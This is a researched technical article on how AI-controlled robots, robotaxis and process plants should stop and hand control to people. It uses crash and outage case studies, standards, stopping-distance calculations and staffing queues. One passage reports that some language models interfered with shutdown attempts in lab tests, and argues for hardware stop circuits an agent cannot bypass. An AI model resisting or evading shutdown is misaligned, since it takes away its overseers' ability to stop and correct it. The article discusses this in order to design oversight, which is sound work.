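An emergency stop and a protective stop have different purposes. Under the definition in ISO (2006), an earlier edition of the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, a single human action starts an emergency stop. Somebody sees a problem and presses the red button. A protective stop comes from a safeguard, such as a scanner or a guard switch, and usually needs no human action. It may happen dozens of times in a shift, and the robot can continue afterwards if conditions are right.

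An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so that the power is off at the end. A protective stop can also be category 2, if a safety-rated function checks that the machine stays still. The emergency stop is a last resort for when the safeguards fail, and it can't replace them, because a person might easily need two seconds to find a button.

Stopping doesn't always help, and the scope of ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, excludes machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk (ISO, 2015).

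### Restarting only when a person decides

After an emergency stop, releasing the button should only make a restart possible. The machine must not move until a person gives a separate start command. Someone may have pressed the button because a person's sleeve was caught, and whoever releases it may not be able to see that person. For the same reason, the reset control for a fenced area should be outside the fence, where the whole area is visible.

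The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies the same principle to restarts after any kind of stop. A person must deliberately restart the machine using a control provided for the purpose. Machinery in automatic mode may restart by itself if this does not create a hazard. This exception allows the press robot to continue after braking for someone in the aisle, once they have gone, because the scanner covers the whole danger area there. The exception does not apply to the space between the robot and the press, because a person could crouch there out of the scanner's view.

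After a stop, the AI agent's plan may be out of date, because the part may have slipped in the gripper or a technician may have pushed the arm aside. The robot should delete the old plan, measure its surroundings again and request a new plan. The agent must not be able to send the start command through its network connection, because it could then bypass the requirement for a person's decision.

### When standing still is dangerous

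A safe state is a condition in which the machine can remain without unacceptable risk. For many machines it is standstill with the power off, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that general-purpose robots have no universally safe stopping response. The survey recommends a "task-dependent minimum-risk transition", meaning that the robot moves to whichever condition is safest for the task it is doing. Five machines show how much these conditions vary:

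| Machine | Danger of stopping at once or cutting the power | Safe state | What the machine needs to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | Usually small, but the arm may have pinned a person | Still, brakes on, power off | Brakes, and a way to release them by hand |
| Balancing humanoid | It falls on somebody | Sitting or lying, then power off | Several seconds of power and a working balance controller |
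| Robot holding a load | The load drops or swings | Load on a stable surface, or locked in the gripper away from people | A gripper that stays closed without power |
| Car in a traffic lane | Another vehicle hits it, or it blocks an ambulance | Parked out of traffic, or still with hazard lights if moving is riskier | Onboard sensing, steering and brakes |
| Heated reactor | Heating or the reaction itself continues without cooling | Steam off, cooling and stirring on, pressure relieved | Valves that move to the safe position without power, and a backup supply for the stirrer |

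If a 70-kilogram humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 550 joules, more than twice the kinetic energy of the 200-kilogram press robot at full speed.

The reactor may need attention for hours after the agent stops working. If the reaction warms the contents by one degree a minute once cooling stops, a reactor at 180 °C reaches the damage threshold of 210 °C in half an hour, even with the steam off. Engineers therefore choose a spring that closes the steam valve when the power fails and another that opens the cooling-water valve. A single rule such as "on failure, close all valves" would shut off the cooling water too, and the reactor would overheat to the point of damage.

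The safe state can also change during a task. The press robot should normally withdraw its arm from the press before it stops, but if the arm has trapped a technician's hand against the tool, withdrawing could make the injury worse. A robot that can't tell these cases apart should generally hold still until a person decides what it should do.

### A car that pulled over with a person underneath

An automated vehicle that cannot or should not continue its trip has to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this name overstates the requirement. The SAE document that defines the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimizes it.

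On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructed what followed from two outside reports that Cruise had commissioned:

| Time after the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h, and its software records a side impact |
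| 0.23 s | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car, which is still moving |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a fault mode, and the car slows down |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good after about six metres |

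Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car moved. After a collision, the software made the car either pull over or stay put, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It classified this impact as lateral and therefore initiated a pullover. The recall covered all 950 units of the driverless software, and Cruise states that the car would have stayed in place with the updated version.

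Koopman notes that the investigators identified no hardware or software failure. A watchdog would therefore have had nothing to detect. The car correctly carried out a safety manoeuvre that was wrong for the situation. It might have continued for up to 30 metres if the spinning wheel had not triggered the fault mode. Even when the fault mode was triggered, the software did not recognise that a person was under the car.

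The car moved again a twentieth of a second after stopping, too soon for remote staff to see anything. Koopman recommends that, after a collision, a car locate every nearby pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone underneath it, and wait briefly for remote help before moving. Cars will then block lanes after harmless bumps, and Koopman suspects that public anger over stranded robotaxis pushed designers towards having cars move again quickly. But a car blocking a lane is much less serious than one driving off before identifying what it has hit.

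Cruise may not have described the fault completely. Its filing says that the error can occur when a pedestrian is low on the ground in front of the car. Koopman concludes from the outside reports that the pedestrian was at least partly on the bonnet before the car ran over her. If he is right, the filing defines the triggering situation too narrowly, and a test based on it could miss related cases. Koopman worked from partly redacted reports, which he advises readers to treat as the most favourable version of events for Cruise.

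### Whole fleets at a standstill

Staying put can be as harmful when many vehicles do it together. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and darkened the traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, so some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which remote help depends on.

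Waymo then paused the service and told the cars to pull over and park, so that it could bring them back in waves. According to its post, this kept the cars from obstructing emergency vehicles during the peak of the recovery effort. But SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports in its account of a public hearing in March 2026 that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

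The two accounts may partly cover different hours, since Waymo's claim is about the period after it had told its cars to park. But Waymo's post doesn't include a count of stalled cars, so the city's figures are better evidence of how the stoppage affected other people.

The individual cars behaved fairly sensibly. Asking for confirmation at an unusual junction is a cautious rule, and it had worked in smaller outages. It caused trouble when it was applied to hundreds of cars that had all lost the same thing at the same time. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving them in a particular order. A car cannot work out that order if it treats its own stop as an isolated event.

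The Apollo Go robotaxi fleet of the Chinese company Baidu had a similar stoppage in Wuhan on March 31, 2026. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a police statement that numerous cars had stopped in the middle of roads and could not move, and a traffic officer who put the number at 100 or more. Reuters also verified a video of the stalled cars. The police reported no injuries. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) adds that some passengers were stuck on an expressway and that there were minor collisions.

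The cause is much less certain. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column published a hundred days later, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud, which triggered a minimal-risk stop on the spot. This would fit what customer service told one passenger, that there was a network fault. However, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), by early September Baidu had restarted the service in some outer districts but still had not published the cause or its changes. The police had referred only to a system failure.

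Accounts of the rescue also conflict. According to the ifeng column, the emergency button and the screen's telephone function gave passengers no effective help, but the passenger quoted by FintecDaily reached someone within about 15 seconds and then got out. Both accounts could be true of different cars, since a help line may be able to answer the first callers but be overwhelmed when many more call.

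The consequences went beyond Wuhan. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports that China suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles. The ifeng column describes a draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, that would require a car's onboard systems to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance. If a lost connection did stop the Wuhan cars, this rule would address the fault, but it would do little about a faulty software update that disables every car's onboard systems on the same night.

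Factories have the same problem on a smaller scale. If twenty robots stop where they are when the wireless network fails, they may block every aisle, including the way out of the building. Each robot should have a local rule for moving slowly out of exits and crossings, and should be able to follow it without permission sent over the network.

### The humanoid that did not switch off

At the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing, a humanoid robot fell on its back and thrashed its arms and legs on the exhibition floor. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* reports that the robot's remote-control connection had apparently failed, and that several engineers struggled to restrain it and switch it off. An opinion column in Mint says staff had to pin it down to switch it off.

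This evidence is thin because both accounts seem to rest mainly on videos and neither includes an explanation from the manufacturer. The lost connection may not have caused the fall. A controller that works well while the robot is standing may also produce violent movements once the robot is lying down, because its attempts to regain balance no longer work, but that is only a guess.

Even so, the videos illustrate why one fixed response to a lost connection isn't enough for a humanoid. Cutting the power would make a standing robot fall, but it is the obvious response once the robot is on the floor and no longer has to balance. A simple onboard tilt sensor could distinguish the two cases without a network or an AI model. Mint's columnist argues for a physical switch that cuts power to movement and does not depend on Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot. That switch also has to be somewhere other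 than on the robot's back, since nobody should need to reach between the limbs of a thrashing robot.

### How far away the stop must begin

A stop protects a person only if it begins early enough. For a fixed machine, ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, gives the minimum distance between the safeguard and the hazard as the person's approach speed multiplied by the total time the machine needs to stop, plus an allowance. It assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. For a robot that is itself moving, the calculation must also include the distance the robot travels. ISO/TS 15066 contains this version of the calculation, along with limits on contact forces, and most of its content is now in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots.

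With steady braking, the protective distance *S* is

*S* = *v*ₕ · (*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ · *t*ᵣ + ½ · *v*ᵣ · *t*ₛ + *C*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *t*ᵣ the reaction time before braking begins, *t*ₛ the braking time and *C* a margin. The person keeps walking during both periods. The robot travels at full speed while the system reacts and averages half that speed while braking.

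Suppose the builder has fitted the press robot with a faster scanner and stronger brakes than in the earlier calculations. It now reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops from 1.5 m/s in 0.5 seconds, and the margin is 0.2 metres. The second row shows what happens if the stop command first travels through a network that adds 0.4 seconds:

| Route of the stop command | Person walks | Robot moves before braking | Robot moves while braking | Margin | Total |
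|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the robot | 0.96 m | 0.15 m | 0.375 m | 0.2 m | 1.69 m |
| Through the network | 1.60 m | 0.75 m | 0.375 m | 0.2 m | 2.93 m |

Sending the stop command over the network adds 1.24 metres to the distance needed, because the person and the robot approach each other at 3.1 m/s throughout the delay. The scanner assumed earlier detects people at three metres, so a networked stop would leave seven centimetres to spare. If the robot travels at 0.3 m/s with the same brakes, it needs 0.57 metres for a local stop and 1.33 metres for a networked stop.

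The margin of 0.2 metres is also rather small, since it has to cover both errors in the measured positions and the distance that an arm or hand can reach into the danger area before the scanner reacts. For a scanner that monitors a horizontal area, the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 requires an allowance of at least 0.85 metres, because a person can lean over that area. If the same allowance applies to the press robot's arm, the totals rise to 2.34 metres for the local stop and 3.58 metres for the networked one. The networked stop would then need a scanner with a longer range.

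Stronger brakes shorten the stopping distance but can dislodge the load. Stopping from 1.5 m/s in half a second means decelerating at 3 m/s², nearly a third of gravity. A loose metal part on an oily tray could slide off, so the builder has to secure the load or lower the speed.

The 0.4 seconds should be the longest delay that can occur, but an ordinary network does not guarantee a maximum delay. If the connection fails, the stop command never arrives. A common solution is to let the robot move only while it keeps receiving permission, so that a broken connection also stops it. The time the robot waits before treating missing permission as a stop command then counts as part of the reaction time. With a wait of 0.3 seconds and the original margin, the protective distance is 2.62 metres.

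### Commands that outlive the agent

Ending the AI process may not stop the machine. Queued movements and the last setpoint remain in effect, and a press that has begun its stroke will finish it. A command delayed by network congestion can even arrive after the process has ended.

Every movement command should have an expiry time, and the motion controller should delete its queued commands as soon as a stop begins. It should also number sessions so that it can reject late commands from earlier ones. Setpoints are harder to handle because a reactor always needs a target. The plant can replace an expired setpoint with a conservative one that engineers chose in advance, and raise an alarm so that an operator reviews it.

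The agent may also restart automatically, since many servers relaunch a crashed program within seconds. This is useful for a website, but on the press robot, a restarted planner could read "load the press" from its saved task list and continue with no record that the arm is still inside. A new process should start without permission to move and get it only through the restart procedure.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and checks that they can no longer use any system. Telling an agent to stop is not enough if the software around the model still lets it use its tools. The article also calls for testing agents together, since one agent may continue work that another began. In a factory, the drill should include the machines. After the agent's login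 has been withdrawn, someone should confirm that the press controller rejects the agent's commands and that nothing is still moving.

In an emergency, the safety controller should first bring the machine to its safe state. Staff can then withdraw the agent's access and end its process. If they first end a process that keeps a humanoid robot balanced, the robot will fall. It's better to run balance control in a separate onboard program, so that it keeps working without the agent.

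In laboratory tests, some language models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down. A stop function that relies on the model to comply, or that runs on a computer where the agent can change files, is therefore unsuitable as the main protection. The stop circuit should be on the machine, in safety-rated hardware that the agent cannot reprogram or bypass, and emergency buttons should act on it directly. A remote operator can have an additional stop button that works through the network, but the machine must be able to stop without it.

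With the stop circuit there, nobody has to determine whether this model, or a future version of it, would resist a shutdown.

### What a stopping test should measure

A supplier's statement that the robot "stops safely on failure" is too vague to accept or reject. An assessor can replace it with measured limits, for example:

| Measure | What to record | Possible limit for the press robot |
|---|---|---|
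| Detection time | From the start of the fault to the stop command | 0.1 s for a person in the scanner's range, 0.3 s for a lost connection |
| Stopping time and distance | From the stop command to standstill, fully loaded | 0.5 s and 0.375 m from 1.5 m/s |
| Final state | Position, load, brakes, stored energy and temperatures | Outside the press, part secured, brakes on |
| Effect on others | People, vehicles and machines that the stop endangers or delays | No blocked exit, no contact, no other machine starts |
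| Restart | What causes the next movement, and which commands survive | Old commands deleted, no restart after an emergency stop without a person |

The distances should be based on the slowest stop rather than the average. If the brakes once take 0.8 seconds instead of 0.5, the protective distance for the local stop grows from 1.69 to 2.39 metres, and a scanner set to trigger at 1.69 metres would begin that stop too late. Testers should therefore test with the heaviest load, warm brakes and the most slippery floor that the operating domain allows, and deliberately trigger each failure.

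Assessors should also keep recording after the machine has stopped. A robot arm can sag as a worn brake slips, and a reactor can keep heating up for half an hour after the agent's last command. If the Cruise test had ended at the first standstill, 1.78 seconds after the impact, it would have missed the dragging.

Companies seem least willing to publish how their stopped machines affect others. At the San Francisco hearing, according to SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. A buyer of factory robots can require the equivalent figure in the contract, and can also test a whole fleet by switching off the wireless network during a quiet shift. The robots have stopped in acceptable places if someone can still push a stretcher from the far end of the hall to the exit.

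For the restart test, staff switch the network back on after ten minutes, while one robot's emergency button is still pressed and an old "load the press" command is waiting on the server. That robot should stay where it is, even after someone releases the button. It may move only once a person has checked the press and given the start command, and it must then follow a new plan.

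## Handing control to a person and back

A press robot that has stopped safely may still need someone to free a jammed part or decide where it should go next. Takeover takes four main forms, which give that person very different amounts of control:

| Form | What the person controls | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or worker on the spot | The machine itself | A technician moves the robot's arm out of the press | The person may be busy with something else, or standing in the danger zone |
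| Remote driver | Steering, speed and brakes over a network | Someone steers a stalled car to the kerb | Network delay, and no feel for the vehicle |
| Remote assistant | A single answer, approval or suggested route | Someone confirms that a road is closed | The person sees only what the vehicle sends, and cannot brake |
| Plant operator | A valve or motor that a control loop normally sets | An operator adjusts the steam valve by hand | The process has been running without the operator's attention |

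A remote driver replaces the driving software, while a remote assistant gives advice and the software continues to drive. The two roles look alike because both involve a person watching live camera pictures on a screen.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and six other operators of automated vehicles described how they use remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. At all seven companies, remote staff mainly advise. Only Tesla lets them drive in service. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can take direct control of an almost stationary car and move it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

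### From the alert to the return of control

Suppose the robot is driving at 1.5 m/s towards a shelf that sticks out into the aisle, above the height that its floor-level scanner covers. A camera shows an object there, but the model can't identify it. If an operator in a control room has to deal with this, the takeover might go as follows:

| Step | What happens | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The robot's software recognises that it needs help | 0.3 s |
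| Alert | A sound and a message reach the operator | 0.2 s |
| Orient | The operator finds the right screen and works out what is around the robot | 4 s |
| Decide | The operator chooses to stop the robot or steer it round | 1 s |
| Act | The operator uses the control, and the command reaches the robot | 0.5 s |
| Confirm | Robot and operator both register who now has control | Alongside the action |
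| Hand back | The operator returns control, and the agent makes a new plan | Often minutes later |

The first five steps take six seconds, and the operator spends most of that time on orientation. The alert can shorten this step by including the robot's position, its load, the question to answer and the last few seconds of video. A technician standing in the aisle would orient much faster, but may have to walk to the robot first.

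The confirmation step prevents gaps and overlaps in control. If the robot gives up control as soon as it sends the request, nobody controls it while the operator looks for the right screen. If the operator and the agent can both send commands, one may steer left while the other steers right. The motion controller should accept movement commands from only one source at a time, and switch only after the new source has accepted control. Emergency stops must work throughout, whoever has control.

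When the operator hands control back, the agent has to measure the scene again before it plans anything, as it does after a stop. Any extra permission the operator used to free the robot should end when control returns to the agent.

### Switching a control loop to manual

Process engineers call a transfer "bumpless" if the valve or motor doesn't jump when control passes between the automatic controller and a person. In the reactor from the earlier examples, the steam valve is 40% open and the temperature is at its target of 180 °C. If the manual control still holds an old value of 70%, switching to manual will suddenly open the valve to 70%. A bumpless design copies the current 40% into the manual control before the switch.

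The return to automatic is harder, because the controller has a memory. A common type calculates the valve opening *u* from the error *e*, the number of degrees by which the temperature is below target:

*u* = *K* · *e* + (*K*/*T*) · ∫ *e* d*t*

The first term depends on the present error, and the second adds up past errors. In this example, *K* is 2 percentage points of valve opening per degree, and *T* is five minutes. Before the operator takes over, the error is zero and the second term supplies the whole 40%.

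Now the operator holds the valve at 40% for 20 minutes while the reactor sits four degrees below target. If the controller keeps calculating in the background, its second term grows by 1.6 points a minute, from 40% to 72%. The first term adds another 8 points, so the valve jumps from 40% to 80% when the operator switches back to automatic. A bumpless controller resets the second term to 32% at the switch, so the total is 40% and the valve starts moving from where the operator left it.

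An AI agent that chooses the setpoint can undo measures that prevent the valve from jumping when control is transferred. If the agent still plans to raise the setpoint to 185 °C and sends that value immediately after the transfer, the valve will jump anyway. The plant should hold the current setpoint until the agent has read the new state, and then limit how quickly the setpoint can change.

Vehicles have a similar problem when a remote driver's steering wheel points straight ahead but the car's wheels are turned. Tesla's letter says that direct control can begin only when the car is stationary, after the system has checked the connection and the health of the car. This greatly reduces the danger of a mismatch.

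### Confusion over who is in control

People may fail to notice a smooth transfer of control. A technician might believe that the robot is in manual mode when it's only waiting for the aisle to clear. When the technician steps back, the scanner no longer detects anyone and the arm moves.

Mode confusion occurs when a person expects a machine to behave as it would in one mode while another is active. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought it likely that the pilots meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that controlled vertical speed, so the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute. Pilots set both values with the same knob, and the two looked much alike on the display.

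On the press robot, a light visible from every side should show whether the agent, a person or nobody can move it. The motion controller should supply the signal for this light, since the agent's own record may be out of date. Workers also need to know what each mode permits. "Manual" should mean that the robot won't start by itself, even if the scanner shows an empty aisle.

### How long people need

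Most of the evidence on takeover times comes from cars. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) describes a simulator study of 26 drivers, who either monitored the automated car or read a newspaper until the system prompted them to take over in non-emergency conditions. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control at a simulated 70 mph, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in the shortest time and 800 metres in the longest.

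Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. Stanton concluded that designers should accommodate the whole range of times rather than the mean or median. The experiment may have made the task too easy in one respect. The requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so the drivers had little time to become absorbed in their newspapers or fall asleep.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They collected 520 average times, one for each group and condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Comparisons within the same studies show what made people slower or faster:

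| Difference in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a visual signal only (few studies) | −1.41 s |

Age had no consistent effect. Because people take over faster with practice, tests with repeated takeovers can make a system look better than it is, since someone's first takeover in months is likely to be slower.

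The mean of 2.72 seconds is a poor basis for a safety limit. Zhang and colleagues point out that collisions depend on the slowest responses, and that the averages left out people who never responded. Only five of the studies used real cars. The researchers warn against using their analysis to set a general time budget, which is the time between the takeover request and the moment the automation reaches its limit.

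Real-world takeover times are not necessarily longer. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites records of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. But those records probably come from trained test drivers who were watching the road, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a passenger reading a newspaper or a factory operator overseeing 20 robots could take over.

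### Why a fast reaction can be a bad one

Takeover time usually ends at the driver's first deliberate input. Liang and colleagues note that researchers often define this as turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. A driver who jerks the wheel in the wrong direction after one second is therefore recorded as having taken over quickly.

In one reviewed experiment, drivers given five seconds to take over did so after 2.10 seconds on average, and those given seven seconds took 2.89. The researchers still recommended allowing at least seven seconds. People with more time use some of it to check the mirrors and understand the situation, while those with too little tend to brake or steer too hard. Eriksson made a similar point about ordinary handovers, where sudden braking or swerving may needlessly endanger other road users.

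Liang and colleagues therefore propose adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time, so that the driver can stabilise the car after the first input. In the studies they compare, the recommended budgets imply an average buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This is a rough calculation from a few different experiments, but it suggests that a budget based only on reaction time would be far too short.

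More warning helps only up to a point, because drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues expect results to improve and then decline as warning time increases, but this is still a qualitative proposal, and they call for experiments to measure the effect.

The same trade-off applies at the press, where an operator who clicks "withdraw arm" two seconds after the alert may not have seen that the arm is pinning a technician's hand.

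### Watching a machine that rarely fails

A takeover is slower still if the person has to notice the problem without an alert. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Supervising an automated system becomes more like this experiment as the system improves, because problems become rarer.

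On March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car drove itself, and Uber relied on one person in the driver's seat to intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The car's sensors detect the pedestrian, but the software never classifies her as one |
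| 1.2 s | The software recognises the danger, and a programmed one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 s | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car starts to slow down |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Uber had added the delay to avoid needless emergency braking. It had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving. Every average takeover time in the analysis by Zhang and colleagues is longer than 0.2 seconds, so the alert came too late for a useful takeover.

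The NTSB nevertheless concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator in the car had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards her phone. The board named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing causes. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one a few months before the crash.

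Employers can reduce the decline in attention with shorter shifts, breaks and varied tasks. In the letters to Markey, May Mobility describes a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Waymo avoids much of the problem because its remote staff respond to requests from the cars rather than monitoring them continuously. But the cars then have to detect when they need help. In the aisle example, the operator would not be alerted to the shelf if the camera had missed it.

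### Ten seconds under Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, sets takeover rules for automated lane-keeping on motorways and similar roads. It first covered speeds up to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h. The driver may stop driving while the system is active but must respond to a "transition demand", the request to take over. The system must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to respond.

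If the system knows in advance that it will reach a limit, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the takeover demand early enough to stop the car before that point if the driver does nothing. For an unexpected event, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver has not taken over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand starts. The manoeuvre may begin at once if the system or vehicle has a severe fault.

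At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the usual maximum for the manoeuvre, it needs another 163 metres to stop. The system therefore needs data on a planned limit more than half a kilometre ahead, which usually requires a map as well as sensors.

Ten seconds would not have been enough for the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment. The regulation accounts for this by requiring the system to keep driving during the transition and to stop the car if nobody responds. The system must also carry out an emergency manoeuvre by itself if a collision is imminent.

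### When takeover cannot be the safeguard

Takeover can prevent an accident only if all its steps fit within the time to harm, which is the time left before the damage becomes unavoidable. Suppose this time is four seconds for the robot approaching the shelf. The operator in the timeline above needs six seconds, so the brake command arrives two seconds too late.

Better alerts alone would do little to solve this. Detection, transmission and the operator's hand movement take one second, which leaves the operator three seconds instead of five to get oriented and decide. The operator would have to do that every time, even at the end of a night shift or while helping another robot. The machine should therefore brake on its own as soon as the camera shows an unidentified object, and then call the operator to decide how to continue.

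Lowering the robot's speed can also give the operator enough time to respond. With the brakes from the previous section, a robot at 1.5 m/s needs 0.375 metres to stop. If it has four seconds before it must brake, the shelf is 6.375 metres away. At 0.75 m/s, its stopping distance falls to 0.094 metres, and the time before it must brake grows to 8.4 seconds. The operator's average response of six seconds then leaves 2.4 seconds to spare. That margin may still be too small for a slow response, so the robot should stop by itself if no answer arrives in time.

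A plant operator may have a much easier task. In the reactor example, the operator has 15 minutes, so even a two-minute search for the cause leaves 13 minutes to act. Takeover can be a real safeguard there if the alarm works and somebody is on duty.

### How many operators a fleet needs

An operator can respond to a request immediately only if they aren't already handling another. Suppose a factory has 20 robots, each robot requests help 1.5 times an hour on average, and each request takes two minutes to handle. That makes 30 requests and 60 minutes of work every hour, which leaves a single operator no slack. Because requests arrive irregularly, a queue would form and grow, then level off once enough robots were waiting, since a waiting robot makes no new requests.

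Agner Krarup Erlang developed the standard formula for such queues for telephone exchanges in the early 20th century. If each operator can handle μ requests a minute, λ new requests arrive a minute, and a share *P* of them has to wait, the mean wait with *c* operators is

*W* = *P* / (*c* · μ − λ)

Here μ and λ are both 0.5. With two operators, one-third of the requests wait, so *W* is 40 seconds. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that handling times vary randomly around two minutes.

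| Operators | Time spent on requests | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Requests that wait over 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Nearly all | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 40 s | 12% |
| 3 | 33% | 9% | 5 s | 1% |

The queue stays short because the two operators are idle half the time, though a manager might regard that as wasteful. The mean wait of 40 seconds is misleading because most robots get help at once, while the rest wait two minutes on average. A two-minute wait is acceptable for a robot parked outside the press but not for one blocking an exit, so urgent requests should go first.

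The formula fails when the same fault stops every robot. If all 20 call at once, two operators need 20 minutes to handle the calls, and the last robots wait 18 minutes for help. Even three operators would need about 14 minutes. Staffing for this case would be very expensive, which is another reason to give each robot a local rule for clearing exits. The robotaxi stoppage in San Francisco showed how such a backlog can spread into the streets.

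### What robotaxi companies have disclosed

Waymo has the largest published ratio of vehicles to remote staff, at about 43 vehicles per person, compared with ten robots per person in the two-operator example. It reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half of these agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

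The ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests there are and how long each takes. If each request took 30 seconds and agents were busy half the time, they could handle 4,200 requests an hour, or 1.4 per vehicle. But if all 3,000 vehicles requested help at the same moment, clearing the queue would take about 21 minutes. The 30 seconds is an assumption. Waymo's letter gives an average of "a matter of seconds" between a request and the agent's advice, but doesn't give the longest wait or the number of requests.

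Waymo adds that the car resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before an agent answers. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. The letters and follow-up answers did yield some figures for latency, the time that data needs to travel between vehicle and person:

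| Company | What remote staff can do | Disclosed latency, one way |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Advise, or creep a stopped car off a fast road | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph | None |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
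| Motional | Approve or suggest a path | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | None |

Markey's office treats the differences in latency as a serious safety risk, and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. This matters for remote driving at Tesla, where a car moving at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres in that time. It matters much less when a person only advises the car, because they need seconds to look at the scene and answer. The extra 100 milliseconds when Waymo's advice comes from the Philippines therefore matters little, provided that the car checks the advice against its current surroundings. The office's report acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

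The case for regulating remote assistance is stronger where the advice can be wrong. Senator Edward J. Markey's report cites an NTSB investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Several companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would reject unsafe suggestions, but in this case the check evidently failed. Markey's office has announced a bill to set standards for latency, staff qualifications and reporting.

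### A safeguard or someone to blame

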